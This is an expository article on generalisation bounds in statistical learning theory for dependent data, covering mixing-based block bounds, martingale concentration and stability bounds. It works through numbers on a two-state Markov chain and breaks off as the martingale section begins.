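# Generalisation bounds for learning from dependent sequences

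## What a generalisation bound says and where independence enters

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much worse a predictor can do on new data than it did on the data used to train it. Such bounds belong to statistical learning theory, which studies when success on past examples is evidence of success on future ones. They matter because nobody can measure a predictor's error on data that do not exist yet.

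Most of the theory assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from one fixed distribution. Much real data violates this assumption. Each word of a sentence depends on the words before it, today's temperature depends on yesterday's, and a robot's position depends on where it was a moment ago. Zimin and Lampert (2015) point out in *Conditional Risk Minimization for Stochastic Processes* that even the textbook case of sorting e-mail into spam and non-spam violates it, because later messages in an exchange depend on earlier ones. There are three kinds of bounds for such sequences. All three are easiest to understand as responses to the same step in the i.i.d. proof, so that proof comes first.

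### Loss, risk and the gap

An example $Z$ usually consists of an input and a target, such as a photograph and the name of what it shows. A predictor $h$, also called a hypothesis, is a rule that turns the input into a guess at the target. The loss $\ell(h,Z)$ is a number, here between 0 and 1, that scores the guess. The most common loss is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. The hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of predictors that the learner (the training procedure) chooses from.

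Two averages of the loss matter. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, a university textbook, defines them in the standard way:

$$\hat R(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(h,Z_i),\qquad R(h)=E[\ell(h,Z)].$$

The empirical risk $\hat R(h)$ is the average loss of a predictor $h$ on the $n$ training examples. The expected risk $R(h)$ is its expected loss on a new example from the same distribution. The difference, $R(h)-\hat R(h)$, is the generalisation gap. A classifier that gets 10% of its training examples wrong and would get 13% of new ones wrong has a gap of 0.03.

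For a predictor fixed before seeing the data, the gap is zero on average, and estimating its risk is no harder than estimating the bias of a coin from some tosses. But a learner picks a predictor for its low empirical risk, which may be partly luck. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after seeing each candidate take one shot. The more poor archers try out, the more likely it is that one of them hits the bull's-eye by accident. A bound therefore has to account for both the chance error in a single estimate and the effect of choosing among many predictors.

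### The bound for independent examples

For a single predictor $h$ fixed in advance, let $D_i=R(h)-\ell(h,Z_i)$ be the amount by which the loss on example $i$ falls below its expectation. Each $D_i$ has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1, and the gap is the average of $D_1,\dots,D_n$. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that this average reaches a given level $\varepsilon$.

Take any number $\lambda>0$. The gap is at least $\varepsilon$ exactly when $e^{\lambda\sum_i D_i}$ is at least $e^{\lambda n\varepsilon}$. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random quantity reaches a level $c$ with probability at most its mean divided by $c$. Hence

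$$P\big(R(h)-\hat R(h)\ge\varepsilon\big)\;\le\; e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon}\;E\Big[e^{\lambda\sum_i D_i}\Big].$$

The expectation on the right is the moment generating function of the sum. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and for independent variables the mean of a product is the product of the means:

$$E\Big[\prod_{i=1}^n e^{\lambda D_i}\Big]=\prod_{i=1}^n E\big[e^{\lambda D_i}\big].$$

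Hoeffding's lemma, which holds for any mean-zero variable confined to an interval of length 1, caps each factor at $e^{\lambda^2/8}$. The whole bound is then $e^{n\lambda^2/8-\lambda n\varepsilon}$. It is smallest at $\lambda=4\varepsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is below $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. (All logarithms here are natural ones.)

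This guarantee does not yet cover the predictor the learner ends up with. That predictor depends on all the examples at once, so its empirical risk is no longer a sum of independent terms, as Wilson (2025) notes in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. The solution is to prove the guarantee for every predictor in the class simultaneously, so that it holds for whichever one the learner picks, by whatever method.

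Suppose that the class is countable, so that one can list its members, perhaps in an endless list. Before seeing the data, give each predictor a weight $P(h)\ge 0$, with the weights adding up to at most 1. This weighting is the prior. Seldin treats $\delta$ as a "confidence budget" and hands each predictor the share $P(h)\delta$. Hoeffding's inequality with this smaller failure probability gives each predictor a margin of its own:

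$$\varepsilon(h)=\sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)}+\log\frac1\delta}{2n}}.$$

The last ingredient is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. Here the sum is $\sum_h P(h)\delta\le\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $h$ in the class at once,

$$R(h)\;\le\;\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)}+\log\frac1\delta}{2n}}.$$

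If the losses range over an interval of length $\Delta$ instead of 1, the square root is multiplied by $\Delta$. The result is often called the Occam bound, and *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) cites versions of it from Langford's 2002 work.

With 1,000 predictors of equal weight, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the numerator is $\log 1000+\log 20\approx 6.9+3.0=9.9$. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives a margin of about 0.022. A predictor from this class with a training error of 10% therefore has an expected error of at most 12.2%, with 95% confidence. The margin would be 0.012 for a single predictor and 0.029 for a million. It grows slowly because the size of the class enters the bound only through its logarithm, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

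*PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (2014) points out that the prior weights need not express anybody's beliefs, and Wilson adds that a badly chosen prior makes the bound loose but not false. The proof does require the weights to be fixed before the data arrive. A common choice is to weight predictors by description length. A predictor that takes $b$ bits to write down in some suitable code gets weight $2^{-b}$, so the complexity term of the bound, $\log 1/P(h)$, becomes $b\log 2$. Requiring the set of predictors to be countable is a mild restriction, since any predictor that fits on a computer is a finite string of bits.

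The bound can be true but vacuous, meaning no better than what random guessing guarantees. Seldin gives the example of predicting from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day of the month. There are $2n$ students, the training data are $n$ random draws from them, and the class contains all $2^{2n}$ possible assignments of "even" and "odd". Some predictor in the class fits the training data perfectly, but its predictions are no better than guesses for the unseen students, who make up at least half of the total. Its expected error is therefore at least 1/4. With equal weights, the bound is above $\sqrt{\log 2}\approx 0.83$ however large $n$ is, while random guessing guarantees an expected error of 0.5.

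### The one step that needs independence

The proof uses independence only where the moment generating function of the sum splits into a product. The other steps do not need it, because Markov's inequality applies to any non-negative random variable, Hoeffding's lemma concerns one variable at a time, and the union bound holds for any events. Hoeffding's inequality does not need the other half of the i.i.d. assumption, the common distribution. Without a common distribution, however, the average expected loss on the training examples may differ from the expected loss on a new example.

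Without the factorisation, the formula can give too small a margin. Suppose a copying error repeats each of 100 distinct examples 100 times, producing a file of 10,000 examples. Putting $n=10{,}000$ into the formula gives a margin of 0.022 again. But the empirical risk on the file equals the empirical risk on the 100 distinct examples, so the correct $n$ is 100 and the correct margin is about 0.22.

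The proof shows where the factor of ten comes from. The sum of the $D_i$ is now $100(D_1+\dots+D_{100})$, with one term per distinct example. Its moment generating function is a product of 100 factors, each with $100\lambda$ in place of $\lambda$, and Hoeffding's lemma bounds the product by $e^{10^6\lambda^2/8}$. If all the examples were independent, the bound would be $e^{10^4\lambda^2/8}$. Making the exponent 100 times as large has the same effect on the final bound as dividing $n$ by 100, so the margin grows by a factor of $\sqrt{100}=10$.

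The naive bound can actually fail on the file with duplicates. Let the targets be unpredictable fair coin tosses and the 1,000 predictors be arbitrary, unrelated rules, so that each has an expected risk of 0.5. On 10,000 distinct examples, the luckiest predictor would have a training error of about 0.484, a gap of 0.016, which is within the margin of 0.022. On the file with duplicates, the luckiest would be wrong on about 34 of the 100 distinct examples, a gap of 0.16. That is about seven times the naive bound's margin, but still within the margin of 0.22 for 100 examples.

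Dependence can even keep the average from converging to its expectation. An exercise in Seldin's book is to construct identically distributed zero-one variables whose average is always at least 1/2 away from its expectation. One answer is to toss a fair coin once and copy the result $n$ times. The average is then 0 or 1 and the expectation is 1/2, so they differ by 1/2 for every $n$.

### Conditioning on the past

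Duplicates are an easy case because two entries in the file are either copies or unrelated. In most sequences, each observation contains some new information and repeats some from earlier observations. Describing this partial dependence requires a few concepts from probability theory.

Let $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ now be the training sequence in order of time. The data-generating process is the probability law of the whole sequence, and one can always write it as a chain of conditional distributions:

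$$p(z_1,\dots,z_n)=p_1(z_1)\;p_2(z_2\mid z_1)\cdots p_n(z_n\mid z_1,\dots,z_{n-1}).$$

This factorisation is an identity and requires no assumptions. For text, each factor is the distribution of the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) describes its training data this way. In the i.i.d. case, all the factors are the same distribution and don't depend on earlier observations.

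The conditional expectation $E[\ell(h,Z_t)\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_{t-1}]$ is the average loss at step $t$ over the possible values of $Z_t$, with the observed past held fixed. (If a predictor takes earlier observations as input, as a language model does, they count as part of $Z_t$.) Before the past is known, the conditional expectation is random because its value depends on the past. Averaging it over all possible pasts gives the ordinary expectation $E[\ell(h,Z_t)]$.

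In a Markov chain, the next state depends on the past only through the current state. A chain with two states, 0 and 1, will serve as a running example. At each step it changes state with probability 0.05 and otherwise stays where it is. It therefore produces long runs of zeros and ones, averaging 20 steps each, and a sequence of 10,000 steps contains about 500 changes.

Knowing the present state of this chain says a lot about the next one and almost nothing about a distant one. The probability that the state $k$ steps from now equals the present state is

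$$\frac{1+0.9^k}{2},$$

which is 0.95 for one step, about 0.67 for ten and about 0.503 for fifty. The 0.9 is the second eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities (the first is always 1). *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the same kind of geometric decay, in powers of that eigenvalue, to limit the dependence in its Markov chains. If the probability of a change were 0.5, the states would be independent coin tosses. If it were 0, the chain would be the single toss copied for ever.

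A process is stationary if shifting time changes none of its joint distributions, so any stretch of, say, five consecutive observations has the same distribution wherever it begins. A Markov chain with fixed transition probabilities is stationary only if it starts from its equilibrium distribution, as Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018) observe in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*. For the two-state chain, the equilibrium gives each state probability 0.5. If the chain starts in state 0, the probability that it is in state 1 is 0.05 after one step and 0.095 after two, and keeps rising towards 0.5. From here on, we choose the starting state with a fair coin toss, which makes the chain stationary. Each state taken alone is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, though neighbouring states are nearly always the same.

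The last notion is the martingale difference, a quantity whose expectation given the past is zero. We get martingale differences from any process by subtracting each loss's conditional expectation given the past from the loss itself. Take the predictor that always forecasts state 0, with the zero-one loss. If the chain is in state 1, the expected loss at the next step is 0.95, and the actual loss minus this expectation is $0.05$ with probability 0.95 and $-0.95$ with probability 0.05, which averages to zero. If the chain is in state 0, the expected loss is 0.05 and the difference again averages to zero. The losses themselves come in long runs, but after the subtraction the next term has mean zero whatever the past. The terms are still not independent, because the values they can take depend on the current state.

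### Three risks for one predictor

Expected risk is unambiguous for i.i.d. data, but for a dependent sequence its meaning varies with how much of the past one holds fixed. Three definitions are in use.

The conditional risk on seen contexts keeps the past at every training step and redraws only the next observation:

$$R_{\text{seen}}(h)=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n E\big[\ell(h,Z_t)\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_{t-1}\big].$$

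We can imagine a shadow sequence, formed by drawing a second observation at each step from the same conditional distribution as the real one. We score the predictor on the second observation, then discard it and continue from the real one. Kuznetsov and Mohri use such a sequence in their proofs. The expected loss on these second observations is also the risk that Lotfi and colleagues bound for language models. They state that it covers new continuations of the contexts in the training text, not new contexts.

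The next-step conditional risk looks one step beyond the training sequence and holds all of that sequence fixed:

$$R_{\text{next}}(h)=E\big[\ell(h,Z_{n+1})\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n\big].$$

It is the natural target for a forecaster, who has one history and wants to know what comes next. This target can change with every new observation because the conditional distribution can change, as *MACRO* (2018) stresses.

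The marginal risk holds nothing fixed:

$$R_{\text{marg}}(h)=E\big[\ell(h,Z_{n+1})\big].$$

The marginal risk is the average of the next-step risk over all the histories the process could have produced, and for a stationary process it does not depend on $n$. In all three formulas, $h$ is a fixed predictor. To get the risk of a trained predictor, we evaluate the formula for every $h$ in the class and then substitute the one the learner chose. If we substituted it first, the marginal risk would also average over training sequences that might have led to a different choice.

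For i.i.d. data the three risks are equal, because the past carries no information about the next observation and each conditional expectation is therefore $E[\ell(h,Z)]$, which is the $R(h)$ of the i.i.d. bound. They are also equal under a weaker condition, used in *Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning* (2020), that the expected loss of each predictor given the past is the same at every step. In general they are not equal, and Zimin and Lampert warn that the marginal risk and the conditional risk of the next observation can differ drastically. A generalisation gap for a sequence is always one of these risks minus the empirical risk, so two bounds with the same right-hand side may apply to different gaps.

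The first view treats examples far apart in the sequence as nearly independent and uses a smaller $n$. For example, *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data* (2025) recovers the i.i.d. rate of learning with an "effective sample size" in place of the actual sample size. The second view compares each loss with its expectation given the past, so martingale differences replace the independent $D_i$ in Hoeffding's proof. The third view makes no assumptions about how the data arise and compares the learner's total loss on the sequence with that of the best single predictor in hindsight.

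## First view: treat distant examples as nearly independent

In many sequences, dependence fades with time. Knowing that today is unusually warm helps predict tomorrow's temperature but hardly helps predict the temperature three years from now. A long sequence therefore contains many pieces far enough apart to be almost independent, and a theorem about independent data applies to those pieces after a small correction. *Generalization for slowly mixing processes* calls this a popular approach to dependent data and notes that it assumes a stationary process.

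### Measuring how fast dependence fades

Fix a time $t$ and a gap of $k$ steps. Let $B$ be any event that depends only on the observations up to time $t$, and $A$ any event that depends only on the observations from time $t+k$ onwards. If past and future were independent, $P(A\cap B)$ would equal $P(A)P(B)$. Three mixing coefficients measure how far this is from being true:

$$\alpha(k)=\sup_{A,B}\big|P(A\cap B)-P(A)P(B)\big|,$$
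$$\beta(k)=E\Big[\sup_{A}\big|P(A\mid \text{past})-P(A)\big|\Big],\qquad \varphi(k)=\sup_{A,B}\big|P(A\mid B)-P(A)\big|.$$

Here $\sup$ means the largest possible value. The coefficient $\alpha$ measures how far the most dependent pair of events is from independence. The coefficient $\beta$ is the largest change that a given past makes to the probability of any future event, averaged over all pasts. The coefficient $\varphi$ uses the worst past instead of the average. A process is α-mixing, β-mixing or φ-mixing if the corresponding coefficient tends to zero as the gap grows. Since $2\alpha(k)\le\beta(k)\le\varphi(k)$, φ-mixing is the strongest assumption and α-mixing the weakest.

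In the two-state chain, knowing the present state changes the probability of each state $k$ steps later by $0.9^k/2$, so $\beta(k)=\varphi(k)=0.9^k/2$ and $\alpha(k)$ is half that. The coefficient $\beta$ is 0.17 after ten steps and 0.000013 after a hundred.

The β and φ coefficients can also behave very differently for the same process. Take the autoregressive process $Y_t=\theta Y_{t-1}+\eta_t$, where the $\eta_t$ are independent Gaussian noise and $\theta$ is a non-zero number between $-1$ and 1. *Uniform Error Bounds for Quantized Dynamical Models* (Metakalard, Lauer and colleagues, 2026) notes that its β coefficient at gap $k$ falls at least as fast as a constant times $|\theta|^k$. The φ coefficient never falls, because however long the gap, some possible past value is so extreme that its effect outlasts the gap. φ counts that past in full although it almost never occurs.

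Some processes fail all three conditions even though the past has less and less effect on their values. One example starts with a random number between 0 and 1, and at each step adds a fresh coin toss (0 or 1) and halves the result. This moves the old binary digits one place to the right and puts the new toss in front. The number after $k$ steps still contains every digit of the original, so $\alpha(k)$ stays at $1/4$, but those digits change its value by at most $2^{-k}$.

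Weaker conditions, which measure dependence only through functions that change gradually with their input, can cover such cases. *Beyond the Independence Assumption* (Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) places one of them, τ-mixing, just below α-mixing in strength. *Statistical learning for ψ-weakly dependent processes* (Diop and Kengne, 2022) proves bounds under a family of such conditions. For predictors with $s$ degrees of smoothness and $d$ inputs, the bound on the gap shrinks like $n^{-s/(2s+2d)}$, which is close to the i.i.d. rate of $n^{-1/2}$ when $s$ is much larger than $d$.

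### Independent blocks

Most bounds of this kind assume β-mixing and use a method that Yu (1994) developed in *Rates of Convergence for Empirical Processes of Stationary Mixing Sequences* from an idea Sergei Bernstein had in the 1920s. The method divides the training sequence into $2\mu$ consecutive blocks of $a$ observations each, so that $n=2a\mu$. Any two odd-numbered blocks have at least $a$ observations between them.

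We compare the odd blocks with a second set of $\mu$ blocks that have the same individual distributions, including the dependence among observations within each block, but are independent of one another. We get from the first set to the second by replacing the last block with an independent copy, then the one before it, and so on. Each replacement changes the probability of any event by at most $\beta(a)$, because a gap of $a$ steps separates the block from everything before it. After $\mu-1$ replacements all the blocks are independent, and the probability of any event has changed by at most $(\mu-1)\beta(a)$.

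The i.i.d. proof now applies with blocks in the role of examples. The average loss on a block lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the gap on the $\mu$ independent blocks reaches $\varepsilon$ to $e^{-2\mu\varepsilon^2}$. The even blocks obey the same limit. The gap on the whole sequence is the average of the gaps on the two halves, so it can reach $\varepsilon$ only if at least one of them does. For a single predictor,

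$$P\big(R_{\text{marg}}(h)-\hat R(h)\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2\mu\varepsilon^2}+2(\mu-1)\beta(a).$$

For a class of $N$ predictors, we apply the replacement argument once, to the event that *some* predictor has a gap of $\varepsilon$ or more, so the penalty for dependence does not grow with the class. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor in the class satisfies

$$R_{\text{marg}}(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\log N+\log(2/\delta')}{2\mu}},\qquad \delta'=\delta-2(\mu-1)\beta(a),$$

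provided $\delta'$ is positive. This is the i.i.d. bound with $\mu=n/(2a)$ in place of $n$ and a smaller confidence budget. Long blocks leave few of them, while short blocks use up the budget.

### Rademacher complexity

The number of predictors is a crude measure of a class. It is infinite for most classes with real-valued parameters, and it ignores the fact that many predictors may behave almost identically on the data. Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes* (2008), replaced it with a measure of how well the class can fit noise. For $m$ observations, the empirical Rademacher complexity is

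$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_m=\frac2m\,E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\Big|\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_i\,\ell(h,z_i)\Big|\Big],$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ by the toss of a fair coin. The complexity is large if, for most sequences of random signs, some predictor happens to have its losses where the signs agree. A class that can produce every pattern of zero-one losses has a complexity of at least 1, and its bound is vacuous. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R_m$, without the hat, is the average of this quantity over samples of size $m$.

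For losses between 0 and $M$, their theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor satisfies

$$R_{\text{marg}}(h)\le\hat R(h)+\mathfrak R_\mu+M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta')}{2\mu}},$$

with the same $\delta'$ as before and with $\mathfrak R_\mu$ taken over $\mu$ *independent* observations. The proof applies the block method to the largest gap in the class. Replacing one of the $\mu$ independent blocks changes this largest gap by at most $M/\mu$, and McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function with limited sensitivity to each input, then keeps it close to its mean. The complexity term bounds the mean. It involves single observations instead of whole blocks because the average over a block is an average over the positions within it, and one can treat each position separately.

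A learner cannot compute $\mathfrak R_\mu$ without knowing the distribution, so a second version of the bound uses the empirical complexity computed on $\mu$ actual observations, one from every $2a$ steps. The last term of the bound then grows to $3M\sqrt{\log(4/\delta')/(2\mu)}$, with $\delta'=\delta-4(\mu-1)\beta(a)$.

If the data are independent, $\beta(a)$ is zero for every $a$ and we can use blocks of length 1. The first version then has the terms $\mathfrak R_{n/2}$ and $M\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/n}$, while the usual i.i.d. theorem has $\mathfrak R_n$ and $M\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. The two bounds have the same form, but the block argument wastes half of the data.

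The bound on the gap shrinks more slowly when dependence fades slowly. Suppose $\beta(a)$ falls like $a^{-r}$. For kernel methods, a standard family of classifiers, Mohri and Rostamizadeh choose the best block length and obtain a bound that shrinks like $n^{-(r-1)/(2r+4)}$. For $r=4$ this is $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four times for independent examples. For $r\le1$ the bound does not shrink as $n$ grows.

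### What blocks cost on the two-state chain

Take 10,000 steps of the two-state chain, 1,000 predictors whose loss depends on the current state, and $\delta=0.05$. Blocks of 100 steps give $\mu=50$. The penalty $2(\mu-1)\beta(a)$ is only 0.0013, which leaves almost the whole confidence budget. The margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log1000+\log(2/0.0487)}{100}}\approx0.33,$$

compared with 0.022 for 10,000 independent examples. A better choice of block length helps little. Blocks of about 75 steps bring the margin down to 0.29, and with blocks shorter than about 70 steps the penalty exceeds the whole budget of 0.05.

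The chain is less wasteful than this suggests. Consider the fraction of steps it spends in state 1. The variance of one state is $1/4$, and the covariance between states $k$ steps apart is $0.9^k/4$. Adding these up gives the variance of the average:

$$\frac{1}{4n}\big(1+2(0.9+0.9^2+\dots)\big)=\frac{19}{4n}.$$

The average of $n/19$ independent coin tosses would have the same variance. By this measure, the 10,000 steps are equivalent to about 526 independent examples, about ten times as many as the 50 blocks.

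Most of the loss arises because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of each block average. It therefore allows for blocks that are all zeros or all ones, whose averages would have a variance of 0.25. A real block of 100 steps contains about five changes of state, and its average has a variance of 0.043, which is smaller by a factor of about six. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance and can recover much of this factor. Bounding the odd and even blocks separately loses a further factor of nearly two, because it ignores the reduction in variance from averaging the two sets. That reduction falls short of a full factor of two because neighbouring blocks are not quite independent, so the total loss is a factor of slightly more than ten.

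The observations inside a block contribute so little to the block bound that discarding most of them gives a better bound. Metakalard and colleagues keep only one observation in every $a$. Single observations need only be $a$ steps apart, whereas blocks occupy $a$ steps and need a gap as well, so this doubles the effective sample size to $n/a$. On the two-state chain with $a=100$, it leaves 100 observations and a margin of 0.22. The empirical risk in the bound is then the average loss on only those 100 observations.

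### Concentration without blocks

Another response to the loss is to prove an inequality for the dependent sequence directly. In *Concentration inequalities for dependent random variables via the martingale method*, Kontorovich and Ramanan (2008) reveal the observations one at a time and track the expected value of the final average given those revealed so far. This value starts at the ordinary expectation and ends at the average itself. Its successive changes are martingale differences, so if each change is small, the average is probably close to its expectation.

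With independent data, revealing one observation changes the expected average by at most $1/n$. With dependent data, it also changes the forecasts of all later losses. On the two-state chain, the two possible values of an observation lead to forecasts that differ by 0.9 one step later, by 0.81 two steps later, and so on. The total effect on the average is at most

$$\frac1n(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots)=\frac{10}{n}.$$

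In general, let $\theta<1$ be the largest difference that the current state can make to the probability of any event at the next step. Then the multiplier $M_n$ is at most $1/(1-\theta)$, and the probability that the average differs from its expectation by at least $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/(2M_n^2)}$. The bound also holds for other functions of the observations, after rescaling for their sensitivity to each one. The chain need not be stationary, and the same contraction coefficients give bounds for hidden Markov chains, in which one sees only noisy signals of the state.

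For our chain, the inequality as printed gives a bound only as tight as one from 25 independent examples. The paper notes that the constant is not sharp, and a later version by Mohri and Rostamizadeh, with $2n\varepsilon^2/M_n^2$ in the exponent, raises this number to 100. Dependence no longer uses up any of the allowed failure probability, and there is no block length to choose. The remaining factor of five between 100 and 526 arises because the proof allows every observation to be as unpredictable as a fair coin toss, with variance 0.25. The chain changes state in only 5% of steps, so the variance of each new state given the last is $0.05\times0.95=0.0475$.

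Direct inequalities of this form do not always improve on the block method, because they divide $n$ by the square of $1/(1-\theta)$, which is large when the chain mixes slowly. If the probability of a change were 0.005 instead of 0.05, the sharper version would treat the 10,000 steps as equivalent to one independent example, compared with about eight under the block method and 50 under the variance formula.

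Later work on Markov chains removes the square. Paulin, in *Concentration inequalities for Markov chains by Marton couplings and spectral methods* (2015), runs two copies of a chain from different states and couples them so that they meet as soon as possible. The resulting inequality divides $n$ by a multiple of the mixing time, which is the number of steps after which the chain's distribution barely depends on its starting state. *Concentration of measure without independence* (2016) gives a unified account of the martingale method and cites Paulin's paper.

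Spectral methods use the eigenvalues of the transition matrix instead. León and Perron had used them in 2004 for reversible chains, which look the same statistically when run backwards. For an average over such a chain, started in equilibrium, they proved Hoeffding's inequality with

$$n\,\frac{1-\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

in place of $n$, where $\lambda$ is the second-largest eigenvalue, if it is positive. Our chain is reversible with $\lambda=0.9$, so the formula gives $10{,}000/19\approx526$, exactly the number that the variance suggested.

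| Method, for 10,000 steps of the two-state chain | Equivalent independent examples | Margin for 1,000 predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of 100 steps | 50 | 0.33 |
| One observation in every 100 | 100 | 0.22 |
| Kontorovich and Ramanan, as printed | 25 | 0.46 |
| The same with the sharper constant | 100 | 0.23 |
| Spectral method | 526 | 0.10 |
| I.i.d. formula, if the steps were independent | 10,000 | 0.022 |

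The tenfold loss therefore comes from the block argument, not from the chain. The remaining factor of 19 is real for this average, because it comes from the exact variance. But the spectral calculation requires the chain's second eigenvalue, which a learner who sees only the data would have to estimate.

### Stability bounds

All the bounds so far hold for every predictor in a class. *Stability Bounds for Stationary ϕ-mixing and β-mixing Processes* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2010) instead uses a property of the learning algorithm. An algorithm is $\hat\beta$-stable if removing one training example changes the resulting predictor's loss on every example by at most $\hat\beta$. (The hat distinguishes this number from the mixing coefficient.) Kernel methods that penalise complicated predictors are stable with $\hat\beta$ of order $1/n$, because the penalty limits the influence of any single example.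 A stable algorithm cannot memorise individual examples, so its training error should be close to its error on new ones.

The i.i.d. proof makes this precise by swapping a training example for a fresh one. Since the examples are independent draws from the same distribution, the altered training set has the same distribution as the original, and expectations over it do not change. They can change if the sequence is dependent. Suppose the two-state chain is in a long run of zeros and we replace one zero with a fresh coin toss. Half the time we get a single 1 between two zeros, a pattern the real chain produces with probability $0.05\times0.05=0.0025$ when it starts from a zero. The altered sequence therefore no longer follows the law of the process.

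Mohri and Rostamizadeh solve this by clearing space around the example. They discard the $b$ observations on each side of it, and the last $b$ observations before the test point. Stability ensures that the predictor changes little, by at most $\hat\beta$ in loss for each discarded observation. The remaining pieces have gaps of $b$ steps between them, so the block lemma allows us to treat them as independent for a further small cost. For losses between 0 and 1, the gap, averaged over training sequences, is at most

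$$(6b+2)\hat\beta+3\beta(b).$$

Discarding more observations reduces the dependence but disturbs the predictor more. For the two-state chain with $n=10{,}000$ and $\hat\beta=1/n$, the best $b$ is about 50 to 55, which gives a bound of 0.038. Without dependence, $b$ could be 0 and the bound would be 0.0002.

Assuming φ-mixing, the paper uses the inequality of Kontorovich and Ramanan to show that the gap is also small for nearly every training sequence. If $\varphi(k)$ falls like $k^{-r}$ with $r>1$ and $\hat\beta$ is of order $1/n$, the gap shrinks like $n^{-(r-1)/(2r+2)}$, or $n^{-1/4}$ for $r=3$. Under exponentially fast mixing, the rate matches the i.i.d. rate up to a factor of $\log n$. A separate theorem assumes only β-mixing and gives a rate of $n^{-1/8}$ for $r=3$.

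The φ-mixing theorem is false as the paper states it, for the next-step conditional risk, where the test point immediately follows the training sequence. The two-state chain is a counterexample. An algorithm that returns the predictor "state 0" whatever the data is perfectly stable ($\hat\beta=0$). The predictor's empirical risk over a long sequence is near 0.5, but its next-step risk is 0.05 or 0.95, depending on the last state. The gap is therefore about 0.45 however long the sequence, yet for $n=10{,}000$ and $b=100$ the theorem gives a probability below 0.0001 that the gap exceeds 0.31. The error is in a lemma that discards the last $b$ observations. The lemma accounts for the resulting change in the predictor but not for the influence of the discarded observations on the test point. The argument works for the marginal risk, where the test point is independent of the training sequence.

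### Dependency graphs

Mixing coefficients suit dependence that fades with time. For other patterns, Ralaivola, Szafranski and Stempfel (2010) represent the examples as points in a graph and join any two that may depend on each other. They colour the points so that joined points never share a colour. Examples of the same colour are independent, so the i.i.d. argument applies to each colour, and the combined bound replaces $n$ with $n$ divided by the number of colours.

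In the file with 100 copies of each example, the copies of each example all need different colours, so the effective sample size is $10{,}000/100=100$, which is the number of distinct examples. The method also suits ranking, where the training examples are pairs of items and two pairs are dependent if they share an item. It fails if applied directly to the two-state chain, because any two points in the sequence are at least slightly dependent. Every point then needs its own colour, and the effective sample size is 1. To use the method there, one has to cut the sequence into blocks first and accept the mixing penalty.

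### Two uses from 2026

Metakalard and colleagues apply block and spaced-point bounds to models of physical systems that run on small computers. A model with $p$ parameters of $B$ bits each has a description length of $Bp$ bits, so its complexity term is $Bp\log2$. Their first test uses the autoregressive process above with $\theta=0.5$ and 200,000 observations. The loss is the squared error clipped at 36, and the model's empirical risk is about 0.98. With a gap of 17 steps, the shortest that the confidence budget allows, the block bound adds a margin of 3.3 to the empirical risk. A bound that combines spaced observations with Bernstein's inequality adds 0.63.

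Their harder example is a system that switches at random among three modes. With 80,000 observations and 12 parameters, the margins are 19.2 for blocks and 10.4 for spaced observations, compared with 27.8 for an earlier bound based on Rademacher complexity. All three are vacuous because the clipped outputs lie between $-3$ and 3, so a model that always predicts zero has a squared error of at most 9.

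Halgryn and colleagues study deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to estimate the long-run value of each action. The algorithm stores its experience in a buffer and trains on small random batches from it, which theorists have usually treated as independent data. In experiments on standard simulated control tasks, Halgryn and colleagues found that the batches are not independent, but that correlations within them decay roughly exponentially. They prove that if the underlying experience mixes exponentially fast, so do the batches, provided the sampling keeps observations in their original order and never repeats one. The usual method samples with replacement, so it does not meet this condition. Their error bounds under τ-mixing converge more slowly than the i.i.d. bounds, with a worse exponent in the rate, as if the problem had more input dimensions.

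## Second view: compare each loss with its expectation given the past

The block method compares every loss with the marginal risk. During a long run of zeros in the two-state chain, the losses of a predictor such as "always state 0" stay on one side of the marginal risk for many steps, so the deviations add up. Comparing each loss with its expectation given the past avoids this, because each difference then has conditional mean zero, whatever the process. The resulting bound has the same form as the i.i.d. bound, with the full sample size $n$, and the sequence need not be stationary or mixing. It bounds the conditional risk on seen contexts, $R_{\text{seen}}$.

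### The i.i.d. proof, one step at a time

Fix a predictor $h$ whose loss lies between 0 and 1, and let

$$m_t=E[\ell(h,Z_t)\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_{t-1}],\qquad D_t=m_t-\ell(h,Z_t).$$

The average of $D_1,\dots,D_n$ is the gap $R_{\text{seen}}(h)-\hat R(h)$. The only change from the i.i.d. proof is that $m_t$ replaces the constant $R(h)$.

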